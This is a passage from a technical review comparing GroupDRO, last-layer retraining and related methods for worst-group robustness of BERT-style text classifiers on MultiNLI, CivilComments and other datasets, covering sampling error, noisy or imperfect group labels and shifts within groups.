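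A four-group score can therefore improve while the model does badly on comments that mention a particular identity, so a score of 80% on four groups does not indicate a better model than 72% on sixteen. The sixteen groups leave out comments that mention no identity, so the sixteen-group score would not change if a model missed more toxic comments of that kind.

### How large is the sampling error?

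An accuracy p measured on n examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The MultiNLI test set that Sagawa and colleagues created has 123,712 examples, of which about 913 should be entailments with a negation word. A worst-group accuracy of 77.7% measured on those examples has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

The official development set would give much less precise results because it has only about 150 such examples. The standard error would be 3.4 points for one model and about 5 points for the difference between two. Even the 8.4-point lead that Idrissi and colleagues found would be less than two standard errors. A difference of a few points on the official set is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

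Repeating the training does not remove this error, because every run uses the same test examples. The standard deviations reported by Idrissi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues measure only how much scores vary between runs. Agreement between the three MultiNLI studies doesn't remove the error either. Their training groups are exactly the same sizes, so the studies appear to use the same split of the data. If the 913 rare examples happen to favour GroupDRO, they will favour it in all three studies.

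With both kinds of variation included, GroupDRO's lead over equal sampling on MultiNLI has a standard error of about 2.1 points in each study. This assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If they tend to fail on the same examples, as seems likely, the standard error is smaller. The leads of 12.9 and 8.4 points are far too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues found a lead of 3.7 points, which is only 1.7 standard errors, so a well-tuned version of equal sampling may be close to GroupDRO. The lead over ERM is between 9 and 11 points in all three studies, so it is almost certainly real.

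On CivilComments, the precision of worst-group accuracy depends on which group is worst. The WILDS test set has 3,335 non-toxic comments that mention Black people, which gives a standard error of 0.8 points at 70% accuracy. It has only 520 toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, which gives 2.0 points at the same accuracy. If this smaller group is the worst for both models, the difference between them has a standard error of about 3 points. GroupDRO's lead over ERM, between 6.9 and 14.0 points, is still more than twice that. None of the differences between GroupDRO and equal sampling of the same groups (2.1 and 2.7 points behind, 3.8 ahead) is clear. SCER's leads over the best copied baselines are less than one point, well within the error on both datasets.

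Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose two groups both have a true accuracy of 75%, each measured with a standard error of 1.5 points. The lower of the two measurements will average about 74.2%. With sixteen such groups, the lowest would average about 72.4%. The bias is largest when the groups are nearly equal, which is what GroupDRO tries to achieve, so the benchmarks may slightly understate its advantage over methods that leave one group far behind. Choosing a model by its test score biases the result upward instead.

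### Average accuracy, false alarms and training time

GroupDRO has little effect on average accuracy on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues found that it lowered the average by 1.4 points, while Yang and colleagues measured almost no change, from 80.9% to 81.1%. In the WILDS experiments on CivilComments, the average fell from 92.2% with ERM to 89.9% with GroupDRO on label and identity groups. Sampling the classes equally gave a similar average of 89.8%.

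Yang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 81.8% for GroupDRO on CivilComments, compared with 85.4% for ERM. Average accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness there, because a model that called every comment in their test set non-toxic would have scored 82.1%. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is more relevant to a moderator. It fell from 57.8% with ERM to 49.6% with GroupDRO, and was 50.2% with equal sampling. Across their experiments, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their weakest class, and they warn against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure.

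GroupDRO's probabilities were also less reliable. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 8.1 to 12.2 points on CivilComments and from 8.1 to 9.8 on MultiNLI. This matters if moderators use the probabilities to decide which comments to check by hand.

Estimates of how much training time GroupDRO adds vary. Idrissi and colleagues report a typical time of 39 minutes per epoch for both GroupDRO and ERM, averaged over their text and image datasets, and 33 minutes for equal sampling of groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* reports 0.092 seconds per training step for GroupDRO, about 40% longer than the 0.065 for ERM. The overhead probably depends on the code and on how much of each step is spent running the network.

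Subsampling takes far less computation, at five minutes per epoch in the measurements of Idrissi and colleagues. On MultiNLI, their best subsampled model processed roughly 51,000 examples in total, counting repeats, while their best GroupDRO model processed about 1.1 million. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was nine points higher on MultiNLI but no higher on CivilComments. The CivilComments result supports their advice to try subsampling first.

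## Does GroupDRO change what the model has learned, or only how it uses it?

GroupDRO could raise worst-group accuracy in two ways. It could make the network compute better features, such as a clearer signal of whether the premise rules out the hypothesis. Or it could leave the features much as they are under ERM and change only how the final layer weights them. If the second is true, refitting the final layer of an ordinary ERM model might do nearly as well as GroupDRO, with less computation and fewer group labels.

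Suppose a network reduces each comment to two numbers. The core feature c is +1 for abusive content and −1 otherwise, and the spurious feature s is +1 if the comment mentions an identity and −1 otherwise. The final layer takes a weighted sum of the two, and the classifier flags the comment if the sum is positive. If the sum is c + 2s, a harmless comment that mentions an identity scores −1 + 2 = 1 and is wrongly flagged. If the sum is c + 0s, the same comment scores −1 and is not flagged. Both classifiers compute the same features and differ only in their final weights. But if the network had never computed c, no choice of final weights could separate abusive comments that mention an identity from harmless ones that do.

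### How last-layer retraining works

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed changing only the final weights. Their method, last-layer retraining or deep feature reweighting (DFR), has six steps:

1. Train the whole network as usual, normally with ERM.
2. Discard the final linear layer and freeze everything else.
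3. Run the network on held-out examples with group labels and store the features that used to feed the final layer. BERT-Base produces 768 numbers for each text.
4. Draw a random subset with the same number of examples from every group.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the stored features.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, typically ten times, and average the weights.

The smallest group in MultiNLI's validation set has 613 examples, so a balanced subset has 3,678. That is not many for a layer with 2,307 parameters, so the original recipe adds an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Holstege and colleagues penalise squared weights instead. They fit the regressions on one half of the validation data, choose the penalty's strength by worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on both halves.

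Averaging uses more of the data. Ten subsets contain the same 613 rare examples but different common ones, so together they cover about 21% of the largest group, compared with 2% for one subset. For linear classifiers, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores, but LaBonte and colleagues point out that this isn't true for whole networks.

Researchers can also use retraining to measure what features a network has learned. In a balanced subset, the spurious attribute alone carries no information about the label, so the logistic regression can do well on every group only if it can use core features from the frozen network. Since retraining doesn't change those features, a clear difference between two networks after the same retraining probably comes from the features themselves. The result is a lower bound on what the features contain, because a regression fitted on a few thousand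 examples may miss the best linear formula, and some information may not be in a form that can be extracted by any linear formula.

Kirichenko and colleagues had reason to expect a biased model to contain useful features. They trained an image classifier on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds overrode that information. However, in artificial images that paired an easy digit with a harder picture of a car or truck, the features did not reliably distinguish cars from trucks if the digit had predicted the label perfectly in training. Both text datasets are less extreme because they contain thousands of examples that break the pattern.

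### Four training methods before and after retraining

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses retraining to compare ERM, equal sampling of classes, equal sampling of groups, and GroupDRO on four image datasets and two text datasets. One of the image datasets, of chest X-rays, has no group labels for training, so the comparison omits the methods that need them on that dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for BERT, using the four coarse groups of CivilComments.

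| Training method | MultiNLI, before | MultiNLI, after | CivilComments, before | CivilComments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.5 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| Sampling classes equally | 68.0 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 78.5 |
| Sampling groups equally | 62.0 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 79.3 |
| GroupDRO, end of training | 70.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| GroupDRO, early stopping | 73.5 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Retraining the last layer narrows the spread of scores from 11.5 points to 1.7 on MultiNLI and from 19.4 to 2.9 on CivilComments. Once every network had a retrained last layer, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. The best GroupDRO runs gained nothing from retraining, except on one image dataset whose test photographs were newer than the training ones. The researchers conclude that GroupDRO succeeds mainly by learning better weights for the features in the last layer,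 not by learning better features.

The GroupDRO results on CivilComments also suggest that training for too long damages the final weights but leaves the features good. The final checkpoint scored almost ten points below the early-stopped one, but retraining brought it back to 80.2%.

The features depend heavily on fine-tuning. Retraining only the last layer of a BERT model that had never been fine-tuned on MultiNLI gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.4%, compared with 73.8% after five epochs of ERM. The choice of pretrained network made a larger difference than the training method. DeBERTa-Large, a newer and larger relative of BERT, reached 84.8% with ERM and retraining. Without retraining, it scored 81.2%, higher than any GroupDRO result for BERT on this dataset.

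### Is the case as strong on MultiNLI?

On CivilComments, a retrained ERM model comes within 1.6 points of the best GroupDRO model, so better features could account for little of GroupDRO's advantage. The evidence is weaker on MultiNLI because the GroupDRO model in this comparison scored only 73.5%, compared with 78.0% for the model of Idrissi and colleagues. The weaker runs used smaller batches (16) and a longer schedule (ten epochs) than those of Sagawa and colleagues.

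Retraining raised the ERM model's score by 5.1 points, which is most of the weaker GroupDRO model's 6-point advantage but only about half of the 10.4-point advantage that Idrissi and colleagues measured. Their GroupDRO model scores 78.0% with its own last layer, so its features are good enough for a linear layer to reach that score. No linear layer on the ERM features reached it in these experiments.

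The gap between 72.6% and 78.0% may arise because GroupDRO improves the features on MultiNLI, or because retraining fails to find the best final layer. The second explanation is plausible, because retraining lowered the early-stopped GroupDRO model on CivilComments from 80.4% to 77.3%, so the new layer was worse than the old one on the same features. A loss of that size would account for more than half of the gap. The comparison is also noisy, because each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points and the paper does not report how much GroupDRO's results on text vary between runs.

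Holstege and colleagues studied one reason retraining could fall short, which is that linear classifiers tend to rely on high-variance features. A penalty on squared weights contributes to this tendency because high-variance features need only small weights to affect the score. If one feature has 100 times the variance of another, it can have the same effect with a weight one-tenth as large, which incurs one-hundredth of the penalty. Their remedy is whitening, which transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

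Whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier by 13.5 points on the bird photographs, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, with or without group-balanced retraining. It made the MultiNLI classifier rely on directions with less variance, but these were apparently no less associated with negation. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a "simple" feature in this sense, and that the classifier may need it for the task. Unequal variances therefore probably don't explain why retraining falls short of the best GroupDRO scores.

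LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Small, a smaller version of BERT, and measured how widely each group's features spread along the direction in which that group varies most. Among examples with the same label, the smaller group's features spread more widely than the larger group's. A wider spread tends to put more examples on the wrong side of a linear boundary, and retraining only the last layer cannot narrow the spread.

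Imbalance in spread is more clearly linked to accuracy on CivilComments than on MultiNLI. On CivilComments, the label with the greater imbalance also had the larger accuracy gap in all three runs. On MultiNLI, which has three labels, the label with the greatest imbalance had the largest gap in only one of three runs, the rate expected by chance. LaBonte and colleagues did not train with GroupDRO, so their results don't show whether it makes the spread more equal.

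### When retraining made BERT worse

The experiments in *UNMASK* seem to contradict the finding that retraining is enough. *UNMASK* automatically searches for shortcuts in text datasets and uses them to define groups, then retrains either the last layer alone or the whole network (DFR-FT). The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, with six groups on MultiNLI and sixteen on CivilComments.

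| Method | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1 | 71.3 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last layer only | 37.9 | 70.9 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole network (DFR-FT) | 68.6 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 71.8 |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more thorough pretraining. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer worked well for both networks, as in the earlier results. On MultiNLI, it made no difference to RoBERTa and lowered BERT's score by 24 points.

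The 24-point drop in worst-group accuracy is probably not due to chance. The group has only 87 examples, but that still gives each accuracy a standard error of only about five points. BERT's average accuracy also fell by 3.4 points. The 6.5-point gain from retraining the whole network is much less certain.

However, a bad result after retraining does not show that the features were bad. The original last layer scored 62.1% on the same frozen features, so a linear layer at least that good exists, and the retraining procedure failed to find it. The procedure differed from the earlier one in several ways:

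| | *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* | *UNMASK* |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for retraining | Held-out validation data | Data already used to train the network |
| Groups balanced | Label and negation | Label and each of several discovered features, pooled |
| Penalty on the weights | L1 | Squared weights |
| Smallest test group | 886 examples | 87 examples |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining on held-out data gives significantly better results than reusing the training data. A network may separate its own training examples by features that do not transfer to new ones, and a regression fitted on the same examples is not penalised for relying on them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because retraining on reused data worked on CivilComments.

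The groups may matter more. *UNMASK* found nine features that BERT exploits on MultiNLI, including negation, word overlap between the sentences, and long hypotheses. It built a balanced set for each feature and pooled the sets. A set balanced for word overlap need not be balanced for negation, so pooling weakens the balance for each feature. Balancing also makes unusual examples common. Although 88.5% of entailments share more than two words with the premise, only half do in the set balanced for that feature. A last layer fitted to such data may work poorly on ordinary sentence pairs.

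BERT was also sensitive to the fitting procedure. *UNMASK* reports that with an L1 penalty, BERT's average accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa's results stayed within half a point of each other. The paper attributes BERT's instability to the penalty reversing the sign of some weights. But the earlier study also used BERT with an L1 penalty, and its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI varied by only 0.3 points between runs. The combination is therefore not enough to cause the instability, which again points to the data used for retraining.

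The paper that reports the drop attributes it to a new last layer being unable to correct for patterns spread across three labels. The 5-point gain in the earlier study is evidence against this as a general claim, since MultiNLI had three labels there too. The explanation might still hold when correcting for nine features at once. Retraining the same BERT models on held-out data balanced for negation alone would distinguish between these possibilities.

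The conflict is therefore mostly about how reliable retraining is, not about what GroupDRO learns. *UNMASK* did not test GroupDRO itself, but it tested SCER, which adds a penalty to GroupDRO's loss and trains the whole network. With groups based on negation, SCER reached 73.9% for BERT. This is consistent with whole-network training having an advantage on MultiNLI, but the evidence is weak because there were only 87 test examples.

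### Ignoring an attribute and no longer encoding it

A classifier ignores an attribute if changing the attribute does not change its predictions, but the representation still encodes the attribute unless no classifier can recover it from the features. In the two-number example, a classifier with the score c + 0s ignores identity mentions, although s can still be recovered from the features. Last-layer retraining can make a classifier ignore an attribute, but it cannot remove the attribute from the representation because it leaves the features unchanged.

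*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tests how well a network encodes negation by retraining the last layer to predict whether a negation word is present, instead of the label. Guessing would give 50%. Worst-group accuracy on this task was 69.9% for BERT before fine-tuning and 83.6% after ordinary ERM training on MultiNLI, so fine-tuning made negation easier to decode, along with the core features. For DeBERTa-Large, the most robust model tested on MultiNLI, it was 68.3% after fine-tuning. A BERT model trained from random parameters had the clearest encoding of negation, at 94.9%, and one of the lowest worst-group accuracies on the actual task.

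Removing an attribute from the features is not always desirable, because the model may need it for the task, as with negation. *UNMASK* tested LEACE, a method that erases chosen attributes from a representation so that no linear classifier can recover them. On MultiNLI, LEACE lowered BERT's average accuracy by about 15 points and its worst-group accuracy to 35.2%. On CivilComments, it did better than ERM (65.4% against 59.0%) but remained well below last-layer retraining.

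Relying less on a shortcut does not guarantee good predictions. The same researchers edited MultiNLI examples to remove each shortcut without changing the correct label, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Retraining BERT's last layer and retraining the whole network each reduced this change by 62%, but worst-group accuracy was 37.9% with last-layer retraining and 68.6% with full retraining. Part of the reduction may reflect lower confidence, since a less confident classifier puts less probability on its predicted label, leaving less to shift.

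The distinction matters when developers reuse a network. If they take the features of a retrained model and fit a new classifier on data with the old correlation, the shortcut can return. GroupDRO carries the same risk to the extent that its benefit comes from the last layer.

### Choosing between GroupDRO and retraining

GroupDRO usually needs group labels on both the training and validation data, while last-layer retraining needs them only on the held-out data. For CivilComments, retraining therefore needs group labels for 45,180 comments instead of 314,218. Comparisons between the two methods slightly favour retraining because it fits the model on the held-out examples, which GroupDRO normally uses only for tuning.

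The saving is valuable for identity mentions, which human raters had to label, and the loss of accuracy on CivilComments is small. Some developers may not need either method there, because on the same four groups, the partial class balancing that LaBonte and colleagues tested came within about a point of ERM with retraining. They arrived at the same degree of balancing whether they chose it by worst-group accuracy or by the accuracy of the worse class, which requires no group labels.

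On MultiNLI, a text search can label every example's group without manual annotation, and the best GroupDRO models score about five points higher than retrained ERM models. GroupDRO is therefore the better choice there if a developer has enough compute to tune it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* tried four weight penalties and four values of the group adjustment, which means up to 16 full training runs, while retraining takes one pass through the held-out data and a series of small regressions.

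Retraining the last layer is also easier to repeat. A developer who discovers another shortcut after training needs only new group labels on held-out data to refit the layer, whereas GroupDRO would require training the network again. The results on BERT suggest keeping the old layer until the new one performs better on separate data, and checking average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy.

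## When do the predefined groups let GroupDRO down?

GroupDRO can protect a classifier only against differences between the predefined groups. The benchmark groups suit the method because each has one label and one value of the spurious attribute. But developers often have only rougher groupings, such as the forum where a comment appeared, a reviewer's name, or an automatic guess at a writer's dialect.

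### Groups that mix both sides of a shortcut

Suppose a dataset has 400 comments from two forums, and the developer uses the forums as groups.

| Forum | Identity mention? | Toxic | Non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 100 | 0 |
| A | no | 50 | 50 |
| B | yes | 50 | 50 |
| B | no | 0 | 100 |

Overall, 75% of the comments with an identity mention are toxic, compared with 25% of the others. If forum A has weight q, the toxic share is 0.5 + 0.5q among comments with a mention and 0.5q among comments without one. The difference is 50 percentage points for every q, so no mixture of the forums removes the correlation. Increasing the weight on forum B gives more weight to its 50 harmless comments with a mention, but it also increases, by the same factor, the weight on its 100 harmless comments without one, from which the classifier can learn that no mention means no toxicity.

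Weighting comments individually could solve the problem. Tripling the weight of forum A's toxic comments without a mention and forum B's harmless comments with one would give all four combinations of label and attribute the same total weight.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses an abstract example with these proportions to explain why GroupDRO can fail. The paper then builds a similar conflict into MultiNLI by splitting the four negation words into two pairs. The first group contains contradictions with "nobody" or "nothing", and entailments and neutral examples with "no" or "never". The second group swaps the pairs, and the third holds every example without a negation word. In the full training set, about three-quarters of the hypotheses with a word from either pair are contradictions. Giving the first group enough extra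 weight would cut that share to a third for "no" and "never" but raise it to 95% for "nobody" and "nothing".

The second text dataset had about 100,000 tweets, labelled abusive, hateful, spam or normal. A classifier estimated each tweet's dialect. Of the tweets in African American English, 60% were labelled abusive, compared with 18% of those in White-aligned English. The clean partition had sixteen groups, one for each combination of dialect and label. The imperfect partition had four groups, one for each dialect, so reweighting the groups could not change the share of abusive tweets within a dialect.

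To fix this, Zhou and colleagues propose group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), which adds example weights within each group. Once per epoch, or whenever worst-group accuracy on the validation data drops, it sorts each group's examples by loss. Those with the highest losses get a weight of 1/β, where β is a user-chosen constant, and the rest get n_g/n, the group's share of the dataset. GC-DRO multiplies these example weights by the group weights, which change at every step.

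The MultiNLI experiment used β = 0.2, which gives the selected examples a weight of 5. In the group of contradictions with "no" and "never", the method selects about 19% of the examples and gives the others a weight of only 0.05. In the much larger group without negation, it selects about 2% and gives the others a near-normal weight of 0.93. In the small groups, the model therefore trains almost entirely on the hardest examples, which should include many that break the shortcut.

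The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for RoBERTa, averaged over five runs. Testing always used the clean groups.

| Method | MultiNLI, clean groups | MultiNLI, mixed groups | Tweets, clean groups | Tweets, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 70.8 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Sampling groups equally | 67.0 | 67.3 | 55.4 | 26.1 |
| GroupDRO | 77.9 | 69.7 | 56.0 | 35.2 |
| GC-DRO | similar to GroupDRO | 75.3 | 57.3 | 48.4 |

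With mixed groups, GroupDRO lost all of its advantage over ERM on MultiNLI and nearly all of it on the tweets. GC-DRO recovered about two-thirds of what GroupDRO had lost on each dataset. On the tweets, however, GC-DRO's average accuracy was lower, at 72.0% compared with 79.6% for GroupDRO on the same mixed groups.

The result on the tweets is clearer than the one on MultiNLI. The rarest of the nine clean MultiNLI groups should have only about 130 test examples, so an accuracy of 75% on it has a standard error of nearly four points. GC-DRO still needs good group labels, since the researchers chose its settings by accuracy on the clean groups in the validation data. Because it selects examples with high losses, it will also give extra weight to mislabelled ones.

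Imperfect groups do not always cause this much damage. Sagawa and colleagues trained GroupDRO on the celebrity photographs with 64 groups, which combined hair colour with a proxy for gender and several irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the four true groups and 37.8% for ERM. The proxy probably works because the groups still separate most blond men from most blond women, so GroupDRO can give extra weight to the right examples. When Zhou and colleagues used two deliberately conflicting groups for the same task, GroupDRO reached only 42.9%.

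### Comments that belong to several groups

The identity groups in CivilComments overlap, since a comment can mention a Muslim woman or compare Christians with atheists. The sixteen identity-label groups have 148,304 entries in total in the training set, but only about 108,000 training comments mention an identity.

GroupDRO's objective remains valid when groups overlap, because the largest group loss is well defined even if the groups share examples. The standard algorithm can also draw a group first and then a comment from it, which gives comments that mention several identities more chances to be drawn. But overlapping groups can hide failures on combinations of identities. Suppose 3,000 harmless comments mention Black people and 14,000 mention women, including 300 that mention both. A classifier that got all 300 wrong would lose ten percentage points of accuracy on the first group and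 about two on the second, and GroupDRO might never treat either group as the worst.

Making every combination its own group would expose such a failure. In the WILDS experiments, GroupDRO did about as well with 512 such groups as with two or four. But the benchmark reports accuracy for single identities, so this result does not show whether accuracy on the combinations improved.

The finer groups also have little data. About 161,000 training comments mention no identity and fall into just two of the 512 groups, so the others average 212 comments each. Many must have far fewer. If an epoch of ordinary length sampled all the groups equally, a group with five comments would be sampled about 525 times, so the classifier would train on each comment about 105 times and could easily memorise them.

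### When the group label is only a guess

The dialect labels on the tweets came from a classifier, so some of them are wrong, and some tweets do not clearly belong to any one dialect. Probabilistic-group DRO (PG-DRO), which Ghosal and Li (2023) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replaces the single group label with a probability for each group. The loss of group g becomes

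L_g(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(g) ℓᵢ(θ) / Σᵢ pᵢ(g)

where pᵢ(g) is the probability that example i belongs to group g and ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. A tweet with a 60% probability of one dialect and 40% of another counts partly towards both, instead of wholly towards the likelier one.

The probabilities can come from a classifier trained on a small set of examples with group labels. In CivilComments, they could also come from the share of raters who saw each identity in a comment, a share that the benchmark rounds to yes or no.

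Soft membership represents uncertainty about an example's group, which is different from overlap. A comment about a Muslim woman belongs fully to two groups, with no uncertainty about either. Probabilities also can't make up for missing information. If every tweet had the same group probabilities, every group's loss would equal the overall average, and the group weights would have no effect.

### Hundreds of small groups

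Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, trained DistilBERT to predict the star ratings of product reviews, from one to five, with each reviewer as a group. The validation and test reviewers did not appear in the training data. For Yelp and IMDB, the researchers chose validation and test reviewers whose texts differed from those in training. The table gives the lowest accuracy on any one reviewer, in per cent.

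| Dataset | Training reviewers | ERM, validation | GroupDRO, validation | ERM, test | GroupDRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1,252 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Yelp | 500 | 34.0 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 27.0 |
| IMDB | 666 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 10.8 |

GroupDRO did not beat ERM on the validation data for Yelp or IMDB, and it led by only half a point on Amazon. On the test data, it did worse on Amazon and IMDB but nine points better on Yelp (27% against 18%). Each Yelp test reviewer has only 100 reviews, so that difference has a standard error of about six points, without accounting for each figure being the lowest among more than 500 reviewers.

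A steadier measure is the accuracy that 90% of reviewers exceed. On this measure, GroupDRO matched ERM on the Amazon test data but scored 3.0 points lower on Yelp and 0.9 points lower on IMDB. Its average accuracy was also 1.9 to 3.8 points lower than ERM's. The WILDS experiments on Amazon reviews had similar results, with GroupDRO scoring 53.3% on the same measure and ERM 53.8%.

The number of groups is probably not the main cause. Liu and colleagues also simulated data with 1,000 training groups of 75 examples each, where GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy by five to nine points in all four settings. But a new reviewer may not resemble any mixture of the training reviewers, so GroupDRO's guarantee does not apply. Each reviewer's group may also contain several ratings, and an unusual writing style can occur in many groups to varying degrees. Giving one reviewer extra weight then does little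 to separate style from sentiment.

Liu and colleagues propose spreading the extra weight over several poorly performing groups. Their method, discounted rank upweighting, ranks the groups by training accuracy after each epoch, with rank 0 for the worst. Groups up to a chosen rank C then get the weight

w = log₂(C + 2) / log₂(rank + 2)

and all others get a weight of 1. With C = 10, the worst group has a weight of 3.6, the next 2.3, and the group at rank 10 has 1. A version that ranks groups by percentile reached 17.3%, 23.0% and 20.0% on the worst Amazon, Yelp and IMDB test reviewers. All three figures are above ERM's, but they have the same sampling problem. On the 90% measure, the gains over ERM were between 1.0 and 2.9 points.

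Small groups also make it hard to choose between models. Liu and colleagues ranked 16 candidates by their accuracy on the worst validation reviewer and compared this with their ranking on the worst test reviewer. On Amazon, the two rankings had a cosine similarity of 0.72, slightly below the 0.74 for ranking by average validation accuracy. A weighted sum over the worst tenth of reviewers did better, at 0.84, and broke the frequent ties that arise when a score depends on only 75 reviews.

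### A hard group can take all the weight

A group's loss may stay high because its labels are partly random, however good the classifier is. Suppose a developer again uses two forums as groups. On forum A, raters chose the wrong label for a random 30% of comments of each kind. The best possible classifier would give the recorded label a probability of 0.7 or 0.3, and its average log loss would be 0.61. On forum B, the lowest achievable loss is 0.05.

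Suppose the losses have fallen to 0.65 on forum A and 0.20 on forum B. Forum A can improve by 0.04 and forum B by 0.15, but GroupDRO uses the total losses to set the weights. With equal starting weights and a step size η_q of 0.1, forum A has 90% of the weight after 50 steps and 99% after 100. Training on forum B, which has more room to improve, almost stops. The objective does not penalise this, because the largest loss is the same whether forum B's loss is 0.05 or 0.60.

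Oren and colleagues' correction subtracts an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss, which they get from a simpler model. With perfect estimates, GroupDRO would compare the remaining losses, 0.04 and 0.15, and forum B would have 75% of the weight after 100 steps. But poor estimates could move the weight to the wrong group, and a simple model may perform poorly on a group for reasons that would not affect a better model.

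Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, met the same problem in speech recognition, where the groups were languages. Their loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so GroupDRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages that the model recognised best. The researchers knew of no reliable way to estimate the lowest achievable loss for each language, so they changed the weight update instead:

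q_g ← q_g × exp(η_q L_g / (q_g + α)), followed by rescaling

A group that already has a large weight now gains less weight from a high loss. If the losses stay fixed and every group keeps some weight, the weights settle where q_g + α is proportional to L_g. With α = 0.1, forum A gets 82% of the weight and forum B gets 18%. With α = 0.5, however, forum A would still take all the weight.

The full method also computes losses on batches with similar total durations. It lowered the worst language's error rate by up to 47.1%, with improvements on all five sets of languages that Bartelds and colleagues tested. The smoothed update could work for text classifiers too, but it limits the weight of any group with a high loss, including one the model could still learn to classify well.

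### Wrong labels in the usual groups

When each group has a single label, as in CivilComments, label errors put comments in the wrong group. A harmless comment that a rater marks as toxic is placed in a toxic group, and its loss is high whenever the classifier correctly predicts that it is harmless. GroupDRO may then give that group more weight.

Even a modest rate of label errors can fill much of a rare class with mislabelled examples. About 11% of the training comments are toxic. If 10% of all labels flip at random, 47% of the comments labelled toxic are harmless, and if 30% flip, 77% are. At the 30% rate, training that concentrates on the "toxic" groups would mostly use harmless comments.

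Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, ran this experiment on CivilComments. They compared GroupDRO with three methods that use group labels only on validation data:

- AFR retrains the last layer of an ERM model with extra weight on examples that the model found difficult.
- KNN-RAD first corrects labels that disagree with those of similar examples, then retrains the last layer.
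- POTER, their own method, weights each training comment before training by comparing its BERT features with those of validation comments that have the same label. For the runs with added noise, these reference comments included equal numbers that fit the shortcut and that break it. The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of points into another.

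The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| AFR | 66.2 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| KNN-RAD | 69.6 | 65.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| POTER | 71.0 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 63.1 |

GroupDRO lost 19 points at the highest noise level, while AFR lost only three. The paper's explanation is that noisy data led validation to select almost equal example weights for AFR, which made it close to ERM with balanced classes. If so, simple class balancing handled the errors much better than GroupDRO. But the table has no plain ERM results, so it doesn't show whether GroupDRO would do worse than ordinary training. GroupDRO's score at 30% noise also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

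POTER was best with little or no noise, but at 30% noise it was level with AFR and KNN-RAD. Its advantage was much larger on images. All three alternatives rely on validation data with clean labels, which a developer with noisy training labels may not have. Flipping labels at random also simplifies real labelling errors, since raters are more likely to disagree about sarcasm or reclaimed slurs than about plain insults. The CivilComments experiment did not test errors of that kind, which would concentrate in particular identity groups.

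### Change inside a group

GroupDRO assumes that the contents of each group stay the same. The MultiNLI group of entailments with a negation word shows why this assumption might matter. Zhou and colleagues found that 86% of the hypotheses in this group contain "no" or "never", and only 14% contain "nobody" or "nothing". A classifier could have a low loss on the whole group and still do badly on later data in which "nobody" and "nothing" were common.

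The hierarchical uncertainty sets of Jo and colleagues allow for some change of this kind. For each training example, their algorithm moves the features that feed the network's last layer a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, then computes the group weights and the training update from this higher loss. The maximum distance is ε/√n_g, where ε is a constant set by the user and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. On MultiNLI, the smallest group's features could therefore move 6.7 times as far as the largest group's.

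They tested the method on the celebrity photographs by training only on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8%, while the new method reached 72.1%. They left text to future work, because text datasets seldom have the labels needed to see changes within a group. Splitting MultiNLI by negation word would be one way to test this on text. The result is hard to predict, because a small movement in feature space need not correspond to any realistic change of wording.

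### Shortcuts that nobody named

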